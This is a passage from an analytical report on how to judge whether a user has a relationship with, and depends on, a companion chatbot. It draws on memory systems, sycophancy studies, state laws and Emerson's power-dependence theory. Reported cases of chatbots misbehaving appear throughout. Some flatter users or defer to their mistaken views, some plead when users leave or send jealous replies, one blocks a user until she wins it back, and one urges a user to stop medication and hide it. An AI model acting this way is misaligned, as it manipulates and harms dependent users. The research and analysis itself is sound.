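Passing all four tests shows that a relationship exists, but not what kind. A patient can have an ongoing relationship with a dentist, but Sweet's definition of gaslighting requires an intimate one. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, sort relationships by how far people expect them to involve care, fair exchange, hierarchy, and sex or romance. In earlier research, Americans expected strong care between siblings, little exchange or hierarchy, and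 no romance. They expected less care and more exchange and hierarchy between a boss and an employee. A chatbot acting as a language tutor and one acting as a romantic partner may both pass the four tests, so an annotator can use the same four headings to record the role a chatbot plays for its user.

### How persistent memory works

Chatting with a language model does not alter the model, unless the company later trains it on the chats. To produce a reply, the model processes text that includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The *context window* is the most text it can process at once, and anything outside the window has no effect on the reply. Some windows hold more than a million tokens (word fragments). Jain and colleagues had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, and the records averaged 34,416 tokens, so two weeks of ordinary use can fit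 in such a window.

Many apps condense the record instead. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe three steps, to which companion apps often add a fourth:

1. **Extraction.** Software, typically a language model with its own instructions, writes short notes from a conversation, such as "has fallen out with her sister".
2. **Retrieval.** When the user starts a new conversation, the software selects the notes that look relevant. Some systems fetch all of them.
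3. **Insertion.** The software puts the notes into the prompt, often as a bulleted list ahead of the user's message, and the model processes them like any other text.
4. **Unprompted messages.** A timer calls the model when the user has written nothing. If the prompt includes the notes, the app can ask how things are with the sister.

The notes that a memory system returns can be very brief. For one set of test conversations, with up to four turns on each side, the system Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes totaling 47 tokens.

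*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) gives an example of carry-over through a note. A user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent writes in the user's profile that the user prefers this method. In a later chat, the agent has no access to the first conversation but relies on the note in its answer. Carry-over can also be unwelcome. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described unwanted resurfacing of their history as well as successful continuity, and either would pass the test.

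Switching memory off removes less than one might think:

| Part | What it adds to carry-over | What is left with memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Everything earlier in the same conversation that still fits | All of it, if the user returns to the same conversation |
| Stored facts or summaries | A selection from earlier conversations | Only what the user has written into the persona's description or pasted in |
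| Retrieval into the next prompt | An old fact in a new conversation | Nothing, so the user has to repeat it |
| Unprompted messages | Contact that the user did not start, with references to the past | Greetings that would suit anyone |

Users remember earlier conversations even when the chatbot doesn't, and that may be enough for them to feel closer to it over time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions; for another, it received a profile drawn from a survey; and for the third, it retained nothing. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, at about the same rate in all three groups. The researchers set the topics and paid people to come back, so the result may not hold for those who return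 by choice. The study also lasted only five days.

Memory did seem to change what people told the chatbot. The number of personal disclosures in their messages rose faster in the memory group, although its members did not report disclosing more than the others. According to Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory (1973), people form deep bonds largely by disclosing more, and more intimate, things to each other. If that applies to chatbots, memory could affect closeness over months even though no difference appeared within a week. In an earlier trial that Akbulut and colleagues discuss, access to past chats made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

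If memory is switched off, an annotator should record that only the user carries anything over between conversations. The chatbot's behavior can still repeat without memory. The same model with the same system prompt may plead with a user every night with no record of having done so before, and the user would still experience a pattern.

### What memory changes in the model's replies

The best-studied effect of memory on a model's behaviour is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a simulated user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a question that the misconception could lead it to answer incorrectly. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. With the whole conversation in its context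 window, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it received notes from a memory system instead, the rate rose to 41.2% with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 3.7%.

The researchers mainly blame extraction, because the notes keep the user's opinion but can lose the reply that corrected it. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user conceded the point. Two friends who argued last week will usually both remember the argument, but a chatbot with this kind of memory may start the next conversation with a note of the user's view and no record of its own objection.

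Jain and colleagues had five models give advice with and without records of students' real conversations. The advice concerned ten situations from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The researchers measured the share of responses that didn't suggest the person was at fault. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile of the student, that share rose by 45 percentage points, from 30% to 75%. It rose by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but didn't change significantly for GPT 5.1. Full conversation histories had much smaller effects on the first three models, between 2 and 12 points.

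Filler text made of unrelated conversations, with nothing about the student, raised Gemini's agreement by 9 points, compared with 12 for the student's own history. Some of what looks like a chatbot adapting to a particular person may therefore be an effect of any long context. To test whether a user's past changes the reply, an evaluator can send the same message with the user's stored notes, with no notes, and with unrelated text of the same length. Only a difference between the replies with the stored notes and those with the unrelated text shows that this user's past had an effect.

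The two studies found different results for OpenAI's models. The students' profiles had little effect on GPT-5.1, while notes easily swayed GPT-5.2 on moral questions. This could be because the notes in Bensal and colleagues' test bore directly on the question, while the students' profiles were general. The companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. They still show that stored notes can change a reply substantially, which is all that carry-over requires.

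### The objection that the bond is one-sided

A critic can accept all of this and still say that a relationship needs two participants and that Mara is the only one. On this view her attachment is parasocial, in Donald Horton and Richard Wohl's 1956 sense of the term. The critic could cite Manzini and colleagues, who write that an assistant can simulate caring but can't care if caring involves feeling concern and nothing is there to feel it. A user's disappointment or anger also can't affect an assistant as it would affect a friend. Reinecke and colleagues add that people in a caring relationship are supposed to meet each other's needs, and on most current theories an AI system has no needs for the user to meet.

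Television is an imperfect comparison, though, because a character speaks the same lines to every viewer, while a chatbot responds to what each user types. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that a companion chatbot responds in the moment, shares a history with the user, and appears to be someone. Characters in novels and films may have richer personalities, but they can't adapt to a reader's or viewer's history. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, could respond to its users but kept no lasting history with them. These differences matter particularly for manipulation, because a chatbot can deny what it told a user the night before or plead harder when the user tries to leave, which a television character can't do.

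The critic is still right that Mara's bond with the chatbot isn't mutual. The chatbot responds to her, but it has no life in which she matters. If she deleted the app tonight, the model would be no worse off.

Whether that is enough depends on why a clinical label requires a relationship. In Sweet's and Stern's accounts of gaslighting, the relationship matters because of its hold on the target, and a user can feel such a hold whether or not the chatbot takes part in the relationship. People can also become deeply involved with someone who does not exist as they imagine. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) gives the example of catfishing, in which a person uses a false identity to deceive someone online, and the victim forms a real attachment to the invented partner.

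Unlike a chatbot, a catfisher has motives, but motives belong under intent, which is a separate precondition from the relationship. An evaluator who cites the chatbot's lack of motives to deny both the relationship and the intent counts one fact twice. Applying the concept of coercive control to chatbots is harder to defend against the critic, because Evan Stark's concept concerns people whose lives are bound together, and a chatbot has no life to bind to the user's.

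Users mostly understand what they are talking to, though people who raise this objection sometimes suggest otherwise. The heavy ChatGPT and Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed formed deep attachments to the chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities, a tension the researchers call "bounded personhood". They valued its emotional resonance, as they might a friend's, but also its constant availability and a tolerance that no friend could match.

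Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. Some users felt guilty when a companion chatbot seemed hurt by their absence, even though they knew it was artificial. Others corrected the chatbot when it forgot details and kept written biographies for it. The researchers selected posts partly for words that suggest attachment and distress, so we can't tell from them how common these experiences are. But the posts are good evidence for the third and fourth tests, because they show that some users work to maintain a shared history with a chatbot.

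### How New York and California define companion chatbots

Legislators have had to draw a similar line. New York defines an "AI companion" in *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025), and California defines a "companion chatbot" in *CA SB243* (LegiScan). Fraser and colleagues describe the California law as closely following New York's, but the two definitions differ on memory.

| Element | New York | California |
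|---|---|---|
| Sustained relationship | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" |
| Memory | "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences" | Not mentioned |
| Unprompted contact | "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" | Not mentioned |
| Personal or social content | "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user" | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" |

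New York's definition joins its last three elements with "and", so a system must have all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* concludes that California's definition is slightly broader because it requires neither retained history nor unsolicited prompts. AveraLabs's spoken companion has a system prompt that makes every call start fresh. If it really retains nothing, it lacks New York's memory element. In California, a lawyer could argue that it can still sustain a relationship, citing the five-day trial in which people felt increasingly close to a chatbot with no memory.

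New York's statute also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and California's excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Another New York provision, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*, uses the state's same definition but exempts game characters that stay within the fiction and don't sustain talk about the user's real life. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed further child-protection bills, including limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Because California legislates quickly in this area, a lawyer should check the text in force.

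These definitions classify products, whereas the four tests concern one user's history with one chatbot. An app can be an AI companion under New York law on the day someone installs it, before she has any relationship with it. Someone who confides in a general assistant every night may pass all four tests, even if the provider shows that it designed and marketed the assistant for research. The legal classification is therefore weak evidence about a particular user, but it is worth checking the chatbot's settings for the design features that the statutes list.

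### Mara and a single long session

Mara has used the chatbot nightly for five months, so she easily passes the first test. Persistent memory is on, so both she and the chatbot can draw on earlier conversations, but an evaluator should still find a reply in which the chatbot does so. She says goodnight to the chatbot and returns the next evening, which is reasonable evidence that she expects to talk to it again.

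Continuity is less certain, because the chatbot's personality changed with the provider's update in the fourth month. If the memory store survived and Mara treats the chatbot as the same companion, she has had one relationship with a disruption in it. If she feels that a new companion has replaced the old one, she has had two relationships, the first lasting about three months and the second at least a month. Either way, she has an ongoing relationship now, but the choice affects whether the chatbot's behavior counts as repeated. If it had denied its own words once before the update and once after, the two denials would form a pattern within a single relationship, but would be isolated incidents if she has had two. It is also unclear whether the chatbot's role in her case is intimate enough for Sweet's definition.

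Roose's evening with Sydney fails the first test because two hours on one day are not repeated contact. Sydney had the earlier messages in its context window, but that is true within any conversation. Nothing in Roose's account suggests that he expected to talk to Sydney again, and the partner was not stable, since the persona changed partway through. A longer session would also fail. Twelve hours of continuous talk could be more intense and more harmful than a month of Mara's evenings, but the user would not have the experience of leaving and coming back to the same partner. An annotator can still consider Kirk-Giannini's account of gaslighting or Klein's description of love bombing for such a session, because neither requires an established relationship.

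## How to judge whether the user depends on the chatbot

How much hold a relationship gives one party depends on what the other would lose by leaving it. People have ongoing relationships with hairdressers they could replace within a week, so Mara's relationship with the chatbot doesn't by itself show that she depends on it. Dependence is a causal precondition in most of the definitions compared earlier, so it mainly affects how well a tactic works and how much harm it does. An evaluator needs to judge Mara's dependence by more than her hours in the app.

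### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson objected to calling someone powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of a relationship and derived it from dependence. A depends on B when B can help or hinder A in getting something A wants. That can be anything from oil to reassurance, and A may not be consciously seeking it. A's dependence rises with how much A wants the thing (*motivational investment*) and falls with its availability outside the relationship. Alternatives reduce dependence less when they are harder to take up, so a job offer across the street makes a worker less dependent on her employer than the same offer in a distant city.

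Emerson then sets power equal to dependence:

*P*(B over A) = *D*(A on B)

Power here means how much of a user's resistance the chatbot could overcome. It shows only when the chatbot tells the user to do something they would rather not do, so it can go unnoticed through months of pleasant conversation.

In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends the first child but not the second. The second child wants to play as much as before, but the first now has another playmate. Emerson predicts that the first child will slowly come to dominate the second, even if none of them understands why.

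He did not give a formula for combining investment and availability, because he considered that an empirical question. The following arithmetic is an illustration and not Emerson's own. Score investment from 0 to 1, score availability as the share of the comfort that the user could get elsewhere, and multiply:

dependence = investment × (1 − availability)

A user with an investment of 0.8 who could get a quarter of the comfort elsewhere has a dependence score of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If she could get three quarters of it elsewhere, her score would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is two thirds lower, even though she wants the comfort just as much. A user with an investment of only 0.2 and no alternative also scores 0.2.

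Emerson's phrase "inversely proportional" literally means dividing by availability. That gives 3.2 and about 1.07, the same threefold difference. But the result grows without limit as alternatives disappear, and a user who could get everything elsewhere would still score 0.8. Multiplication gives more sensible results at the extremes, though nobody has validated either version for chatbot users. The figures help show which facts would change a verdict, but a lawyer should not present them in court.

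### Least interest and accumulated investment

The American sociologist Willard Waller described a related pattern in the 1930s, partly from observing how students dated. According to his *principle of least interest*, whoever cares less about continuing a relationship can set its terms. The University of Connecticut's *Interdependence* gives the example of Mary, who is new in town and goes out with Abe because he is her only way to meet people and go bowling. Abe has power over her even if he doesn't know this. Similarly, someone judging a chatbot doesn't need to establish what information the model has about the user's social life.

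Applied literally, Waller's principle puts every chatbot user at a disadvantage. A language model has no interest in continuing the relationship, so even someone who asks it for a soup recipe cares more than it does. Emerson's theory also gives the size of the disadvantage, because he defines a power advantage as one party's power minus the other's. If the model depends on the user for nothing, its advantage over her equals her dependence on it, which might be 0.6 for someone who relies on it for comfort and close to zero for someone who wants a recipe. The provider wants its customers' money, but it can usually replace one customer easily.

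The psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed the *investment model* from 1980 onwards to explain why people stay in relationships they no longer enjoy. In the model, commitment rises with satisfaction and investment, and falls as the alternatives get better. Investment here means what someone would lose by leaving, such as shared friends, years of effort and a common history, which differs from Emerson's use of the term. In 1995 Rusbult and John Martz applied the model to women who had come to a shelter from abusive relationships. Women with poorer economic alternatives and larger investments were more committed to their partners, and commitment helped predict who went back.

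When a companion chatbot has persistent memory, each conversation adds to a store of information that the user may not be able to move to another app. This investment can make her more dependent on the chatbot even if she enjoys the conversations no more than she did at first.

### Applying the theory to Mara

The facts of Mara's case do not settle how invested she is, in Emerson's sense. Using the chatbot for an hour every night for five months suggests that she wants something from it, but someone who merely found it more amusing than television might do the same. She seems to have few alternatives, because she sees two friends only once a month, but she may also phone them or have a sister nearby.

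| Assumption about Mara | Investment | Available elsewhere | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She relies on the chatbot for comfort, and her friends are rarely free | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| She relies on it for comfort, but her friends answer whenever she calls | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| She mainly wants to be amused before bed | 0.3 | 0.25 | About 0.2 |

It is also hard to tell why she kept using the app after the update changed the chatbot's personality. She may have needed it too much to leave, or she may have wanted someone to talk to and not cared much who it was. A third explanation, based on Rusbult's model, is that she liked the new personality less but didn't want to abandon what she had built up over three months.

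Availability depends heavily on how narrowly an evaluator describes what Mara wants. Friends, relatives and rival apps can all supply some company in the evening, but if she wants this particular companion's company, nothing else can supply it, and her dependence equals her investment. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* points out that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. But on that narrow description, anyone who loves a particular person, dog or football club has no alternative, so an evaluator learns nothing from the comparison with other sources.

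It seems better to describe the need in general terms and then weigh each alternative by how well it would meet that need for this user. A friend Mara would call only in an emergency gives her little everyday comfort. A rival app counts for little if she tried one and gave up after two evenings. A particular companion can still matter under this approach, but only if there is some evidence that the substitutes fail.

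The best evidence would come from times when the chatbot was unavailable. An evaluator could ask what Mara did when her phone broke or the service went down, whom she would tell first if she lost her job, and what she has given up to keep her evenings free. If the logs show that she often says goodnight and then stays another half hour when the chatbot pleads, she may be giving way in Emerson's sense, although politeness or curiosity could also explain it.

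### Frequent use, attachment and addiction

Researchers and journalists often use dependence as a loose synonym for heavy use, attachment or addiction. Each can occur without dependence in Emerson's sense.

| Concept | Central idea | A case without much dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Many hours or sessions | Someone chats every night for fun and would happily watch television instead |
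| Attachment | Seeking comfort and security from the chatbot, with distress at separation | Someone adores her companion but also has a partner and friends who comfort her |
| Addiction | Losing control over use that causes harm | Someone keeps relapsing into role-play that a dozen other apps would supply |

A user can also depend on a chatbot without heavy use, affection or failed attempts to stop. For example, a housebound man might talk to one for only ten minutes a day but have nobody else to help him understand the letters he receives.

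*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing a person's emotions. Logs of Mara's hours therefore show little more than that she has had the opportunity to become dependent.

Attachment has a stricter meaning in psychology than in ordinary speech. The review *Human-AI attachment* reports that some researchers insist on the classic interpersonal definition. Under that definition, an attachment figure must be both a *safe haven*, which comforts a person in distress, and a *secure base*, which gives the person confidence to explore. The person seeks closeness to the figure when upset and suffers when separated from it. Writing "I love you" to a chatbot each morning does not show that a user is attached in this sense.

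Addiction involves a loss of control as well as dependence. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) describes a study in which researchers checked users' posts against six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some users could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit, and one described chest pain when not chatting. The posts show that some people experience their chatbot use as an addiction, but AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, and people who post about struggling to quit are not a sample of ordinary users.

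### Signs of dependence in real conversations

An annotator usually has only transcripts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to find dependence in them. Its Taxonomy of Relational Risks has 14 codes for behaviour that may indicate emotional overreliance, which it defines as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Another 35 codes cover harm to the user, to particular relationships or to the user's wider social life.

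The codes were applied to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after transcripts that consisted only of role-play were removed. At least one overreliance behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' turns. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

Many of the codes behind the 63.2% describe things that people do without depending on anyone, so the figure alone doesn't show dependence. The code found in the most conversations, "genuine companion", appeared in 58. It applies when a user treats the chatbot as a friend or shows concern for it. The code applied most often, "share private life", covers telling the chatbot about family, health or money. A code for relying on the chatbot for comfort or emotional support, which is closer to Emerson's investment, appeared in 16 conversations, or 14% of the total.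 Signs that the chatbot had displaced other people were rarer. Five conversations contained a claim that it was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, and five contained a statement that the user needed human company less.

The researchers coded behaviour and harm separately so they could examine how the two relate without assuming that reliance is harmful. A user may draw real support from a chatbot, and the researchers would miss this if they coded the support itself as harm. Annotators coded a harm only if they found a link to the chatbot in the conversation. They treated a user's misery over a divorce that had nothing to do with the chatbot as background.

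The taxonomy does not completely separate dependence from harm, because "dependency" is also a harm code, accounting for 19 of the 117 instances of harm. That code covers relying on the chatbot for emotional or practical support, which may be excessive or go with reduced autonomy. It therefore overlaps with the behaviour code for emotional dependence, and the two occurred together 11 times. Those 11 cases are weak evidence that dependence leads to harm, since the annotators may have recorded much the same thing twice. Someone reusing the taxonomy to test that link should leave the dependency code out of the harm total.

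Judging a user's dependence on a chatbot requires checking whether she can get other support and expects it to help, as well as whether it exists. When one participant's chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one. She also said that she had good friends but didn't understand how talking to them about her problems would help. In Emerson's terms, these alternatives reduced her dependence less than their existence alone would suggest.

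#### Agreement between annotators

Three to five people independently coded each conversation, then discussed their differences and kept a label only if a majority supported it. The researchers measured the initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They could calculate it for 36 of the 49 codes; the other 13, all for harm, had no confirmed instances. The median was 0.76 overall, 0.73 for behaviour codes and 0.78 for harm codes.

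Annotators agreed least about compulsive return, with an alpha of 0.53, and the final data contain one instance of it. A low count is to be expected, because a compulsion to return shows up between conversations, and the timestamped histories in these donated chats had a median span of 0.1 days. The count is therefore weak evidence of how common the behaviour is among users.

#### What models could detect

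Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three open-weight models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the behaviours. At least one setup met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 codes. No setup met it for compulsive return or reduced need for other people, two codes with six instances in total. For emotional dependence, the best setup had an F1 score of 0.784. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged turns that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds.

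These scores come from test sets in which one turn in five was a true case. In the real conversations, the emotional dependence code applied to only about 1.4% of users' turns, so a flag is less likely to be correct. Suppose a detector has 80% precision and 80% recall on the test sets, which means it wrongly flags 5% of the turns that are not true cases. Among 10,000 ordinary turns, it would find 112 of the 140 true cases and raise 493 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. The false alarm rate might be lower in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose examples of other overreliance behaviours for half of the negative cases. Even so, a human should read the flagged turns before anyone calls a user dependent.

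#### Ratings of 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic had a far larger sample. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. They rated attachment separately from reliance, on scales that an annotator could adapt:

| Level | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user deals with the AI as a tool for tasks | The AI is one resource among many, and the user manages normally without it |
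| Mild | The user enjoys a comfortable routine but keeps an independent sense of self-worth | The user checks it habitually or feels uneasy without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | The user is strongly attached, and the AI substitutes for other relationships | The user has difficulty functioning without it and brings it many problems |
| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI | The user cannot function without it |

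The scales are useful because someone can score high on one and low on the other. They overlap somewhat, because the definition of moderate attachment includes substitution for other relationships, which concerns alternatives. Severe ratings were rare. Of the four user factors, vulnerability, a separate scale for users in acute distress, was rated severe most often, in about one conversation in 300. Reliance was rated severe less often, but still in more than one conversation in 10,000.

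Sharma and colleagues also rated *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't reflect the user's own values. This risk rose with the level of reliance. That fits the idea that dependence makes people easier to influence, but the same model rated both from the same transcript, so a line such as "I can't get through my day without you" could have raised both ratings. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user who seemed desperate in one conversation was fine a few days later.

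### Trials and surveys

Trials can follow the same people for weeks and assign them to different chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. They scored emotional dependence from 1 to 5, combining distress at separation from the chatbot with the feeling of needing it.

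After one week the average score was only 1.45. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial more dependent, lonelier and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how long people chatted, so lonely people may have chosen to chat for longer. The trial also had no group that used no chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without one.

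The randomised comparisons are better evidence. At the same amount of daily use, people who had personal conversations were slightly less dependent afterwards than those who talked about whatever they liked. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence. People using either voice were less dependent than those using text, at least at ordinary levels of use. An annotator therefore shouldn't infer dependence from an intimate topic or a warm voice, or rule it out because the user mostly asks about impersonal topics such as history.

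Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of a chatbot's manner more directly. They altered a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking, which meant displaying emotion and claiming personal experience. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation each.

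| Outcome after repeated use | Result |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions | 2.7 points higher with relationship-seeking versions, and 8.6 points higher with emotional topics than with political ones |
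| Choosing to say goodbye at the end, at the cost of some time | 44% of participants, with about twice the odds found after a single conversation |
| Emotional and social health | No discernible benefit from relationship-seeking versions |

Participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed, while their sadness at parting grew. This is roughly what Rusbult's model predicts if people stay for reasons other than satisfaction. The moderately relationship-seeking version had the strongest effects, and the most extreme one put some people off. Giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, so an evaluator shouldn't treat the memory setting as a measure of dependence.

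Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting rose or fell. In 23% of participants, they found signs of "dependency formation", with sadness rising as liking fell. They estimated one additional person with this profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional instead of political. The comparison between versions is more informative than the 23% because the profile depends on the direction of change. Someone whose sadness rose from very low to fairly low could fit the profile and still be able to do without the chatbot.

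Neither trial measured dependence as Emerson defined it. Distress at separation and a sense of need are partial signs of a person's investment, but they don't show whether the person could get the same thing elsewhere. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) comes closer to measuring those alternatives because its survey included questions about people's social networks. The survey covered 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats.

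People with smaller social networks were somewhat more likely to say they used the chatbot mainly for companionship, and they were more willing to tell it personal things. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot. More intensive use in general went with higher well-being, which is another reason not to treat hours of use as a warning sign. The survey can't show whether companionship use lowered well-being or unhappy people sought companionship. Even combined with age, gender, relationship status and length of use, network size explained only about 3% of the variation in who sought companionship.

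### How far the evidence shows attachment or addiction

Several reviewers think that researchers have adopted clinical terms too quickly. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. Critics of the concept say there is little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or stop functioning normally. According to *Human-AI attachment*, researchers who insist on the classic definition of attachment similarly argue that studies of people and AI have departed from it.

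The questionnaires are part of the problem. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, many researchers adapted their scales from work on smartphones or social media. Some newer scales may confuse emotional dependence with relying on the chatbot to get things done, and others measure strong attachment without measuring dependence. A programmer who feels lost when the coding assistant is down and a widower who misses his companion chatbot might both score high, but for different reasons. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, cites a definition of generative AI addiction that merges two of the concepts, excessive attachment and difficulty stopping.

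These criticisms seem right about addiction, so an evaluator shouldn't diagnose Mara with anything from her logs alone. They apply less to dependence in Emerson's sense, which requires neither a disorder nor a bond that meets the classic definition of attachment. A healthy person can depend on the only bus that goes to her village. To judge this kind of dependence, an evaluator needs evidence of what Mara wants from the chatbot and where else she could get it, which a questionnaire about craving doesn't provide.

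Emerson's theory remains largely untested on chatbots. Its central claim is that changing a person's alternatives changes the other party's power over them, even if the person wants what that party provides as much as before. To test this, researchers would have to give some users better alternatives, such as regular calls from a volunteer, and see whether those users found it easier to refuse the chatbot's requests. None of the trials or surveys described here did this.

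## What power the chatbot has within the conversation

If Mara depends on her chatbot, it has power over her according to Emerson's theory, but the theory doesn't explain how the chatbot can influence her. In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven identified five sources of power, or *bases of power* (reward, coercive, legitimate, expert and referent), and Raven later added a sixth, informational. They defined the original five mainly by what the person being influenced believes about the other party, so an evaluator can look for each in a chatbot without first deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

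### The six bases of power

*Reward power* is the ability to give people what they want in return for doing as they are asked. A companion chatbot can offer attention, praise and romantic talk, but it usually gives these unconditionally, so they give it no leverage over the user. It gains reward power when it attaches a condition to what it gives. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romances with chatbots. One woman complained that whenever she asked her companion a question, he had to indulge his sexual fantasies before he would teach her anything. This kind of power is severely limited, because she could have asked another chatbot.

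*Coercive power* is the ability to punish. A chatbot can turn cold, insult the user or threaten to harm itself. After quarrels, one participant's AI boyfriend would block her until she made an effort to win him back. But a chatbot that can only write has few ways to punish compared with the man who cut Susan's telephone line, because it can withhold warmth but can't withhold money or use force. It could withhold more if a user connected it to her email or bank account.

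*Legitimate power* comes from the target's belief that the other party has a right to ask. It usually goes with a position, such as boss or judge, and a chatbot holds none. Raven later widened the idea to include the obligations people feel towards those who have done them favours or who can't manage alone. The wider version applies better to chatbots that present themselves as needy or devoted. When another of Chen and Hiniker's participants mentioned her human boyfriend, her companion chatbot sent jealous replies, so she started calling the boyfriend "my boy best friend". She changed her wording as if the chatbot had some right to object, but she still went to visit him.

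*Expert power* comes from the belief that the other party knows better, and it is probably a general assistant's main source of power. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues report in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* that a Character.ai chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking medication for a mental health disorder and to hide the pills from her parents. The excerpt doesn't show whether she did so. Expert power also has limits. Roose, for example, had no reason to think that Sydney knew anything about his marriage.

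Someone has *referent power* when the target likes them, identifies with them or wants to resemble them. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for several weeks to a companion called Day, and one noticed that she had started using exclamation marks because Day did. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that he and his companion could relate to each other because it claimed that it was autistic too and that its family had hated it. An update that changes the companion's character can end this kind of power overnight.

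*Informational power* lies in the content of a message and doesn't depend on who sends it. A good argument can persuade someone whether she reads it in a chat or in a book. Later writers often include control over information as well, so a chatbot that hints at a secret has some power of this kind until the user hears it, even if it has no relationship with her.

### What chatbots reply when users say goodbye

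A goodbye is a good moment to look for the chatbot's power, because the user has just said what she wants to do. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations.

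The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells". It exchanged four messages with each companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They used new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats wouldn't affect the replies. Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost perfectly.

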